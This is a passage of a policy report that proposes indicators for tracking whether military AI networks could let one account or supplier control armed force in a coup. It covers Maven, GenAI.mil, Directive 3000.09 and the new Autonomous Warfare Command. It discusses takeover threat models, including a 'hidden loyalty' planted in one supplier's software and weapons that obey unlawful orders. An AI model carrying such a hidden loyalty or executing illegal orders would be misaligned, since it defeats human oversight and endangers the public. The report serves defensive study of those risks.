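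A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) treated this last use as still to come. The official distinguished a platform for sharing information from one for command and control, and said that moving from the first to the second would be "a big deal". The demonstrations are good evidence that Maven can pass on orders, but they don't show how many units receive orders that way, or that Maven controls any weapon directly.

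The Pentagon most often gives the number of users, which measures only how widely data and advice have spread. A supply officer checking fuel stocks and a commander who can order strikes each count as one user. By this measure, a network that lets a single user command a thousand drones would rank far below one that only lets 100,000 users look at maps.

### Four indicators

In these definitions, an armed unit is the smallest group or machine that can take an order and use weapons by itself, such as a tank with its crew or an attack drone.

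**Reach = armed units that one point can order or control ÷ all armed units**

The point of control may be a system, an account or a supplier. A tracker should calculate the reach of each one and report the largest result, with separate figures for orders and direct control. Suppliers are included because a company that installs software updates may be able to change how weapons behave without sending them an order. Contractors who run a system day to day are included too. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that describes Maven as government-owned but contractor-operated.

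The second indicator is the smallest number of people who must independently approve an order from that point before it takes effect. If a general can replace a deputy who refuses to approve an order, the order needs only one approval, whatever the form requires. Approvals also aren't independent if everyone relies on the same false information, as with the Chinese ship.

The third is the number of independent AI suppliers. Two products from different companies may run on the same AI model, so a tracker has to count suppliers of models separately from suppliers of the software that uses them.

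The fourth measure is the share of armed units that can both operate and refuse orders offline. A drone that lands whenever it loses its link can't carry out a bad order, but it is also useless for defense. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia worked without a link, but it already carried its instructions and had no means of refusing them. A crewed tank can do both, but an autonomous machine should count only if it has rules for refusing unlawful orders and nobody can change those rules over the network.

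### Ten units and two suppliers

Suppose a small force has ten armed units, all linked to one headquarters. Companies A and B supply their software.

| Units | Supplier | What headquarters can do | Can work and refuse offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (uncrewed) | A | Control the weapons directly | No |
| 5–6 (crewed) | A | Send orders to the crew | Yes |
| 7–8 (crewed) | A | Share data only | Yes |
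| 9–10 (uncrewed) | B | Control the weapons directly | No |

Headquarters can order or control eight of the ten units, so its reach is 80%. Its reach by direct control is 60%, and 40% of the force can work and refuse orders offline.

To measure dependence on suppliers, a tracker can borrow the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how concentrated a market is:

**Concentration = the sum of the squares of each supplier's share**

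A supplies 80% of the units and B supplies 20%, so the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With a single supplier it would be 1, and with two it can't fall below 0.5. The index equals the chance that two units drawn at random from the force, with the first put back before the second is drawn, have the same supplier.

Suppose the army worries about depending on A and gives the contract for three of A's crewed units to B. Each company then supplies five units, and the index falls to 0.5, the lowest possible with two suppliers. But A still supplies four of the six units that headquarters controls directly, so the index for those six remains (4/6)² + (2/6)² = 0.56. A tracker should calculate concentration separately for the directly controlled units, and weight them by firepower if it varies greatly.

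Changing the supplier also leaves headquarters able to direct all six uncrewed units. Requiring a second approval for orders from headquarters would force a plotter to recruit another person, but it would not protect against a hidden loyalty in A's software. If A and B both built their products on the same AI model, the index for models would be 1, however the army divided its contracts.

Davidson thinks a tenth of an army's AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. Splitting the force evenly between two suppliers would still leave each with half, and keeping every supplier below a tenth would require at least 11 suppliers, which hardly any army could manage. The more realistic benefit of a second supplier is that its machines might resist a coup. Whether they would depends on how their developers trained them to respond in a constitutional crisis.

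### The American programmes at the end of 2026

The Pentagon's most ambitious plan for connecting its forces is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to link sensors, weapons and commanders across all the armed services and with allies. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) stresses that CJADC2 is a concept rather than a system. It found that six years after the effort began, the services were still pursuing their own projects largely in isolation, and the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress. In July 2026, GAO still listed all three of the report's recommendations as open.

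*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cites sources who said that, by August, the Pentagon had disclosed hardly anything to show that these capabilities were moving beyond fragmented deployments. A Pentagon official did not say whether every command could use the newest tools.

GAO treats this fragmentation as a failing, and it does make fighting a war harder, but it also limits how much of the force can be commanded from any single point. Strict classification rules, which GAO criticises for hindering the sharing of command data, may have the same effect. If the Pentagon follows GAO's advice, it will need deliberate safeguards to replace these accidental barriers.

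Maven has spread much faster. Palantir's 2024 contract initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. By March 2026, all combatant commands used it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. The number of users has doubled about every seven months. Since 1 October, Marine units at every level have been able to get accounts for authorised staff.

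Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in March that targeting used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. The work was slow and tedious, but it gave each of those people a chance to notice something odd. Nobody would have counted them as approvers, so removing them wouldn't change the official number of approvals.

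Maven depends on few suppliers. Palantir provides the platform, and Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model in it when CSIS described the system. By then the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch to another, and promised this would never happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreements to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. Adding models would reduce Maven's dependence on one AI developer but not on Palantir. The former defence official quoted by DefenseScoop warned that if Maven became the main command platform, the Pentagon would be locked in to Palantir for a decade.

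GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, gives staff access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT arrived on 31 August 2026. Staff use the platform for documents, planning, logistics and travel forms.

In June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). He was probably giving the total number of users, because the Department of War (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months. If both figures were right, about 94% of the people who had ever tried it would have been using it daily. By September, GenAI.mil had more than two million users in a single week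 (Graham, 2026).

| Programme | Users | Coverage | Main AI suppliers | Highest degree of connection shown publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 | None of its own, as it is a concept | Fragmented | Varies by project | Varies by project |
| Maven | Over 100,000 (September) | All combatant commands, plus Marine units at every level | Palantir for the platform, Anthropic for the language model (removal ordered) | Orders |
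| GenAI.mil | Over 2 million in one week (September) | Whole department, unclassified work | Google, OpenAI and the makers of Grok | Advice |

GenAI.mil offers three competing models and has about 20 times as many users as Maven, but it is much further from the weapons. Ranking the programmes by number of users would therefore wrongly place GenAI.mil above Maven as a coup risk. Counting suppliers across the whole department would also mislead, because competition is greatest in GenAI.mil, where it matters least for a coup.

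A more useful count is the number of Army fighting units that have received new networks. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that an interim network called C2 Fix has gone to three divisions and one brigade of a fourth. The Army tentatively aims to give C2 Fix's successor, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it has no detailed schedule of which units will get it in which year. DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reports that III Armored Corps was the first to replace an older network with the NGC2 prototype under the Army's new fielding process.

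A division with a new network may still have crews who can refuse every order, so this count gives only an upper limit on the number of units under direct control. The count also doesn't show how many suppliers are independent. The Army has tested two software prototypes in different divisions. Anduril, whose Lattice software underpins NGC2, then won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to expand the network, starting with I Corps, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). Anduril's team for its original prototype included Palantir, so a tracker can't assume that the Army's network and Maven have separate suppliers.

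### NATO and China

According to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Individual members are buying it too. Adamowski (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, that Poland had signed a contract with Palantir.

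Two countries can run the same software on separate networks with separate accounts, so these purchases don't mean that an American officer can command Polish tanks. But countries that share a supplier might also share any flaw in its software. If one fault affected several allied armies, they would be less able to stop anyone who wanted power beyond a single country. A tracker should therefore calculate supplier concentration for the alliance as well as for each member.

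More is known about China's plans than about the state of its networks. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military describes the nearest known counterpart to CJADC2, a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which a command network uses AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an opponent's forces and coordinate strikes on them. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) adds that China made "intelligentization", its term for adopting AI and other advanced technologies, part of its plan to modernise the army by 2035. Chinese law also compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. Several Chinese AI suppliers might therefore be less independent of one another than the same number of companies elsewhere, since one authority could instruct them all.

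None of this gives the number of users, connected units or suppliers, so the tracker should enter "unknown" rather than zero for China on all four indicators.

### Shared weaknesses or an offline army

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, because a flaw or hidden loyalty in one supplier's software could otherwise affect most of an army's machines at once. The growth of Maven, one company's platform, seems to support this concern, since it reached every combatant command in under two years.

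Steckler says most American equipment is crewed and offline, so such a flaw could affect little of it. He adds that the drones now in service mostly use narrow AI built for particular tasks, not the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A fault in a language model that advises headquarters would therefore not necessarily exist in the drones.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because Maven's growth is in data, advice and some orders, while Steckler is mainly describing a lack of direct control. His point about the internet is the weaker part of his case, because a tank with no internet connection may still receive orders through a military network, and the Army is building new networks for its divisions. The crew matters more, because someone who gained control of the network could deceive the people in the tank but couldn't make them fire. Deception can still have large effects, as false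 information did with the Chinese ship.

The best way to decide between Steckler's account and Forethought's concern is to measure the share of armed units that one point in a network can cause to use force when nobody at the unit is able to refuse. Steckler's account implies that this share is close to zero in the US armed forces today. Even a small share could matter for Forethought's concern. A few battalions can be enough for a coup, so 0.1% of the force could matter if one account controlled all of it or all of it ran one company's software. The tracker should break the share down by account and by supplier, and measure it again every year. If the share stays near zero while the number of Maven users keeps doubling, Steckler is right that adopting AI software doesn't by itself transfer control of armed force. If the share rises and most of the units have the same supplier, the danger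 that Forethought describes has become real.

An army could measure this in an exercise with simulated weapons. Umpires would tell everyone at a random sample of armed units to refuse an order, and headquarters would then send it. Any unit that carried out the order anyway would count as directly controlled. The umpires could then cut the link and record which units could still work. The Army already plans to test how NGC2 performs when connections are poor or missing, so it would only need to add the refusal test.

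## Reading changes in doctrine, law and organisation

Written rules can give earlier warning than counts of weapons or users, because an army usually has to authorise a weapon, write doctrine for it and train its operators before the weapon enters service. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes weapons mainly by who selects the target, and it requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If development took four years, an outsider who heard of the first approval when it was given would have about that much notice.

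Rules can also come decades after the weapons they cover. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, told Schneider that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Most were guns and missiles for shooting down incoming threats. The United States issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012.

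War widens the lag between changes in weapons and changes in written policy. Horowitz describes how Russian jamming kept cutting the links to Ukrainian attack drones, so Ukraine began fitting some with software that flies the last kilometre without an operator. Such pressure can change weapons within months, whereas the Pentagon took ten years to revise its directive. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that the revised directive already reflects a dated view of the technology, and they recommend revising it every two or three years.

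A new version may also mean very little. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that officials were discussing an update in 2022, as the directive reached its tenth anniversary. When the update came out, Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Anyone tracking these revisions therefore has to read what changed.

### How to code a document

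Coding here means answering the same questions about every document, so that different people can compare an American directive with a Chinese statement or a draft treaty.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What is its status? | Proposal, order to write a rule, rule in force, or rule withdrawn |
| Who must approve? | Each office, and whether one person can dismiss the others |
| For which weapons and targets? | What the rule covers, and what it leaves out |
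| What are the exceptions and waivers? | Who can grant them, and on what grounds |
| Who has to be informed? | Legislators, courts, allies, the public or nobody |
| Who can change the rule? | One official, a cabinet, a legislature or several states together |

The coder then compares each answer with the previous version and marks it looser, tighter, unchanged or unknown, copying out the wording that justifies the mark. This comparison can show whether a phrase that sounds alarming is new or years old. The coder should also copy the definitions, since Just Security finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means. Ideally, two people code the document separately and then discuss the rows where they differ.

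Adding up the marks would be misleading, because one looser provision can cancel several tighter ones. A new rule might require more testing, training and paperwork but let a single general waive all three. It would get three tighter marks and one looser one, yet a plotter would use the waiver to avoid the new requirements.

### The review in Directive 3000.09

Under the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",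 that the weapon has been or will be tested under realistic conditions, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Many weapons don't go to these officials for review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if their owners don't intend them to work autonomously in any mode. So are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The other exemptions cover operator-supervised defensive weapons that shoot at equipment. The directive also doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. That last exclusion apparently covers software that only recommends targets, so a system like Maven can influence thousands of strikes without a senior review.

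The Department of Defense's 2012 version makes it possible to code the change.

| Question | 2012 | 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many officials approve at each stage? | Three | Three | Unchanged |
| Which supervised defensive weapons are exempt? | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Those, plus weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
| What limits must an attack keep to? | The time the commander intended | The time and the area | Tighter |
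| What happens if an uncrewed weapon loses its link? | Semi-autonomous ones must not pick new targets | No equivalent sentence | Looser in wording |
| Who can waive the review? | The deputy secretary, but never the legal review | The deputy secretary, with no exception stated | Looser in wording |
| Who outside the Pentagon has to be informed? | Nobody | Nobody | Unchanged |

Two of the three changes that loosen the rules are smaller than they first appear. A drone that started choosing its own targets when it lost its link would have an autonomous mode, so the 2023 text would still require senior approval unless another exemption applied. The sentence on waivers no longer rules out waiving the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

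The exemption for uncrewed vehicles changes which weapons need senior approval. Suppose the Army puts a gun on a convoy of driverless trucks, and the gun shoots down attacking drones by itself while an operator watches from a distance. In 2012 that gun would have needed the three officials' approval, but since 2023 it has needed only the ordinary approvals for buying a weapon. The change is sensible for protecting expensive trucks, but it also means that a formation with nobody aboard can defend itself with a weapon that no senior official has considered.

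Neither version of the review offers much protection against a coup from above. The president nominates all the reviewers and can replace the under secretaries. The reviewers have to consider whether unauthorised parties could interfere with a weapon, but not what would happen if an authorised commander gave it an unlawful order. A single deputy secretary's signature put each version into effect, so the rule is about as easy to change as to waive. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of changes to the directive and to report each year on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. That makes it harder to change the directive secretly, though it doesn't give the public access to the reports.

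### The ban that doesn't exist

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people, including some officials, believe it does one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Horowitz (2025), writing about the 2023 text in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite this non-existent requirement.

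The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop has persisted despite the correction. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported a Defense Department official's statement that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop. A tracker who coded that statement instead of the directive's text would record a flexible rule as a strict one. If the Pentagon later published a version that explicitly allowed weapons to act without approval for each attack, the same tracker would report a dramatic loosening, even though such weapons had been permissible since 2012.

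"Appropriate levels of human judgment" can be read broadly. A commander who launches a drone into an area where he expects only enemy tanks has used judgement, even if the drone picks the tank. Horowitz told Schneider that the directive covers developing and fielding weapons, while other policies and the law of war govern the decision to use force. He finds this reassuring because those obligations apply to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone. It is less reassuring for anyone worried about takeover, because a plotter has already decided to break the law and needs only weapons that will follow illegal orders.

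A military may also have a rule and not follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets. Officials said the projects didn't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

### The American documents of 2026

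In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, published the strategy for an "AI-first" force, which is strong evidence of intent. A more specific change came in an order of 9 January, which required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order removed limits that suppliers had set by contract, but it did not change which officials approve a weapon.

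Anthropic refused to give up safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions, including designating the company a supply-chain risk. Horowitz doubts that the Pentagon was trying to build weapons around Anthropic's language models, because he thinks such models aren't ready for that and would struggle to pass the department's own review. If he is right that the dispute was about a possible future request, it is poor evidence that such a weapon was being developed.

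The courts have since disagreed about the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel version, issued under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

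A supplier's control over military AI could either raise or lower takeover risk. A supplier that can switch off or alter the AI is a potential single point of command, so a government can reasonably want that power removed. But a supplier that can refuse is also one more party whose cooperation anyone plotting a takeover would need. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, settles the dispute in the government's favour by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

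The same memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals acting to accomplish a lawful objective. The word "lawful" could support designing weapons that refuse unlawful orders, but if engineers kept only the part about obeying superiors, the definition would support weapons that carry out those orders.

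No update was publicly known by early December, though one may exist. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never be published. The correct code is therefore "ordered, result unknown". Congress has had trouble finding out more. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth for answers by 26 June about the risks of such a fast rewrite. One question in his letter (Gallego, 2026) was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is due to receive most of the new drone money, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

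In June a Senate committee proposed a tighter rule in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would write the directive's review into law, so that a deputy secretary could no longer rewrite it alone. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang reports that the House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and that the Senate text might not become law. The draft would also give a large role to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had asked to cut by two thirds. A tracker should record the reviewers' staff and budget alongside the rule, because an office that can't test weapons may have to rely on contractors' claims about them.

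### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, has proposed a simpler legal minimum. Congress would require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system attacks with lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive weapons that must respond without delay would be exempt. AI systems would also have to meet standards for reliability and oversight before the Pentagon awarded a contract.

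The group argues that people can't form even a minimal picture of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. This rests partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, a very different task from judging whether a building is a barracks. The group's account of the 2003 Iraq war suggests that five seconds is too short. It describes a Patriot missile battery that shot down a friendly aircraft when the operator had less than ten seconds, and concludes that manual control hardly differs from automatic control in so little time.

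The minimum would still be useful, because a weapon would have to be able to wait for a person. It would do much less to slow a willing accomplice, who could still approve 720 attacks an hour.

The proposal is stricter than the directive in that Congress would have to be informed of each waiver, but looser in that an operational commander, who ranks well below the deputy secretary, could grant one. Both changes are hypothetical until Congress acts.

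### What a new command shows

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts as the twelfth combatant command. It is to have "service-like authorities". Combatant commands normally fight with troops and equipment provided by the armed services. A command with some of the services' powers can do more of its own recruiting, training and buying, as US Special Operations Command has done since the 1980s. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to combine buying with operations and create new career paths for "autonomous warfighters".

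A memo of 30 November set the following dates, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Tell the services to create career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
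| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

These steps are good evidence of intent. A four-star commander with a budget and a promotion system will argue for more uncrewed weapons every year, and officers whose careers depend on them will support him. But neither the announcement nor the reported memo changes who approves an attack. The command could buy 10,000 drones, train 10,000 pilots to fly them remotely, and meet every deadline without fielding any autonomous weapons. Its name doesn't show whether it will field them, since the Pentagon often uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" for the same programmes.

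The command may affect who controls the force more than how autonomous the force is. The Senate committee's draft bill also calls for a robotics command, but its weapons would be used in operations through the other combatant commands. Regional commanders would then keep the power to give orders, and the new headquarters would mostly train and equip. If the Pentagon instead put the armed drones under the new commander, one person could order a large share of the uncrewed force. The commander would have the same power in practice if his staff wrote the software and target files for all the other commands' drones. The document that assigns forces to the command would show whether he controls the drones directly.

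Under the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This provision deserves its own code because delegation could give the organisation much of its power without Congress's agreement. It could not provide everything, since creating a combatant command of this kind requires a law, according to Vincent.

### Geneva, China and Russia

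On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to write a text and that the governments left open whether it will be binding. For now the code is "order to write a rule", and every other row is unknown. Once a draft exists, the definition and the exceptions are the first rows to fill in, because states have used both to support restrictions that would not constrain them.

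China provides the clearest example of a stated position that is no guide to what a country will build. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It then defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon would count only if nobody could stop it once it had started and it learned by itself beyond human expectations, which would exclude a drone with an off switch. China could therefore field large numbers of weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous without contradicting its statement.

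Russia has resisted binding rules. Its diplomats argue that existing law is enough, and that human control matters but each state should decide what form it takes. Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, while China abstained. Russia's conduct is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of human control, because the V2U drone and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no link through which a person could have intervened. Russia could reply that whoever programmed the destination was exercising control, and its position is vague enough to allow that.

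American statements need the same check, for example the claim that a human is always in the loop. In his June memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but he offers no evidence. A tracker should code each government's binding commitments and record evidence from wreckage, tests and operations in a separate column.

### How well rule changes have predicted weapons

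The two versions of the directive allow a small test. The lead time is:

**Lead time = date the first weapon enters service under a rule − date of the rule**

A positive lead time means that the rule came before the weapon and gave warning of it. For ships' guns like the Phalanx, the lead time of the 2012 directive is about minus 32 years, because the directive came after the guns.

The lead time is different for weapons that need the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, so the lead time was already more than six years and still running. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons. In June 2026 DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon was still disclosing little about the reviews.

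| Rule | First reviewed weapon in service | Lead time | Result if an analyst had predicted one within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | None by 2019 | More than six years | False alarm |
| January 2023 | Not public | Unknown | Can't be judged before January 2028, and perhaps not then |

Even the one false alarm may not have been false. Breaking Defense points out that the 2019 statement could mean either that no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or that any such programme had received a waiver. If there was a waiver, the analyst would have been right but would never have found out. Weapons that fit an exemption wouldn't appear in the record either.

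A third case is an organisational change, the Pentagon's creation of the Replicator drone programme. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) suggested in November 2023 that the programme might force the Pentagon to decide which autonomous weapons to field. But most of the drones it delivered were Switchblades, whose operators choose the targets. This looks like another false alarm, although Replicator's software projects may have influenced unpublished decisions.

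There are too few cases to calculate a meaningful false-alarm rate, but the misses are more informative. The ships' guns came decades before the rule, and neither the V2U nor Ukraine's last-kilometre software followed any publicly known change of doctrine. In the wars where autonomy has spread fastest, taking wrecked drones apart would have given more warning than reading documents.

Yearly reviews could make false alarms more common. The Pentagon produced two full versions of its directive in the 14 years before Trump's memorandum, and it might now produce one every year. If every new version triggered an alarm, people would soon ignore the alarms. A better tripwire is a specific change in the coded rows, such as a drop in the number of officials who must approve a weapon, or a waiver that an official below the deputy secretary can grant. When such a change occurs, the tracker should record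 which weapon is expected to follow and by what date, so that the indicator can be judged against that record in five years.

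## What outsiders can know and what is classified

An outsider can check a forecast about a new weapon only if someone discloses that the weapon has entered service. Governments classify a good deal of information about military automation. Officials also withhold some unclassified information, private companies hold more, and nobody has collected some of the most useful figures.

### Four kinds of missing data

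Information is classified when an authorised official decides that releasing it would damage national security. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. Facts that are harmless separately can become classified when compiled, because together they may reveal a pattern. In February 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general finished evaluating how the agency that analyses satellite images had integrated Maven. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists that report's title and date and says it is classified. The public knows little else about it.

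Officials can also withhold unclassified material by labelling it Controlled Unclassified Information. A web page about a DoD Inspector General audit of the Army's prepositioned stock (equipment stored around the world for a crisis) lists 12 open recommendations but shows this label in place of their text.

Contractors may have the only copy of a weapon's source code or test logs, and the government's records of its own property at their sites can be wrong. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) reports that auditors looked for a sample of Air Force equipment at five contractor facilities and couldn't find about a third of the items listed in one of the databases.

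Some data have never existed. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Pentagon couldn't fully identify which of its staff worked on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI.

Anyone tracking these indicators needs to know why a figure is missing before asking for it. An inspector with the right clearance can read a classified report, and a contract can require a company to hand over its logs. But declassifying records won't reveal how long officers take to approve targets if nobody has timed them.

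### The best sources for three countries

The delays below are approximate, and run from the event to the first useful public evidence.

| Indicator | Best public source for the United States | Delay | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of single weapons | Test reports, makers' descriptions | Months to years | Software versions and operating modes |
| Functions with a person deciding | News reports after something goes wrong | Months | Approval times and refusals |
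| Uncrewed share | Budget books | None for plans, a year or more for deliveries | Classified programmes |
| Labour in production | Audits, company statements | Up to several years | Hours per weapon, suppliers' stocks |
| Labour in maintenance | GAO's yearly F-35 review | About nine months | Recent rates for most other aircraft |
| Network reach | Official user numbers | Weeks to months | Which units a network can control directly |
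| Rule changes | Directives, laws and bills | Days | Classified annexes, waivers |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports each year on whether the most expensive weapons programmes are on schedule. The latest edition found that some were still delaying milestones.

| Indicator | China | Russia | Hidden in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of single weapons | Parades and arms fairs (often years) | Wreckage (weeks) | Software in weapons nobody has recovered |
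| Functions with a person deciding | Military writings (years) | Prisoners' accounts, captured papers (months) | Nearly all actual practice |
| Uncrewed share | Satellite images, the Pentagon's reports on China (months) | Ukrainian counts of drones launched (a day) | Stocks |
| Labour in production | Company filings, job advertisements (months) | Job advertisements, leaked papers (months) | Hours per weapon |
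| Labour in maintenance | Tenders for repairs and parts (weeks) | Satellite images of idle aircraft (weeks) | Failure rates |
| Network reach | Tenders for command software (weeks) | Radios found in wreckage (weeks) | Who can command which units |
| Rule changes | Laws, statements at the UN (days) | Laws, statements at the UN (days) | Internal orders |

Russia's weapons are easier to study than China's because Ukraine recovers so many of them in the war. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so evidence about its forces consists mostly of documents, displays and overhead images. A tracker may therefore rate Russia as more automated than China simply because experts can examine crashed Russian drones.

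### Money without a description

American budget documents show the funding for some classified programs. A line may give an amount but no description, under the heading "Classified Programs" or a code name such as the Navy's Link Plumeria. In the late 2000s, independent analysts added up such lines and estimated that they made up a little under a fifth of the money for procurement and research.

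If the share were 18% in the 2027 request, about $136 billion would be classified. That is nearly twice the Pentagon's headline total for drones and autonomous systems. The estimate is very rough, since the share may have changed. Part of the money also passes through the Air Force's budget to intelligence agencies, which spend it on things like spy satellites. But adding up classified lines misses programmes whose total is public but whose contents are secret, such as most of the drone dominance fund.

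Special access programmes are restricted further. A Top Secret clearance isn't enough, because each programme has its own list of people allowed to read about it. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes and keeps the existence of others secret. It normally has to report on them to the congressional defence committees, but for the most sensitive ones the defence secretary can waive this requirement and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Most legislators could therefore vote on a budget without knowing that it funds an autonomous weapon.

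### The inventory that leaves out the armed forces

Civilian agencies are much more open about AI because they must publish a list of their AI uses every year. FedScoop reports about 3,600 uses in the 2025 list, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. GovExec (2026) puts the increase at 105%, apparently because it starts from a lower count for 2024.

Neither figure includes the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the White House budget office's instructions for the list, exempts both. It also excludes AI in other agencies' national security systems. The public can learn more about a civilian agency's scheduling software than about software that recommends military targets, because the same instructions require civilian agencies to certify whether they use AI to schedule meetings or unlock phones.

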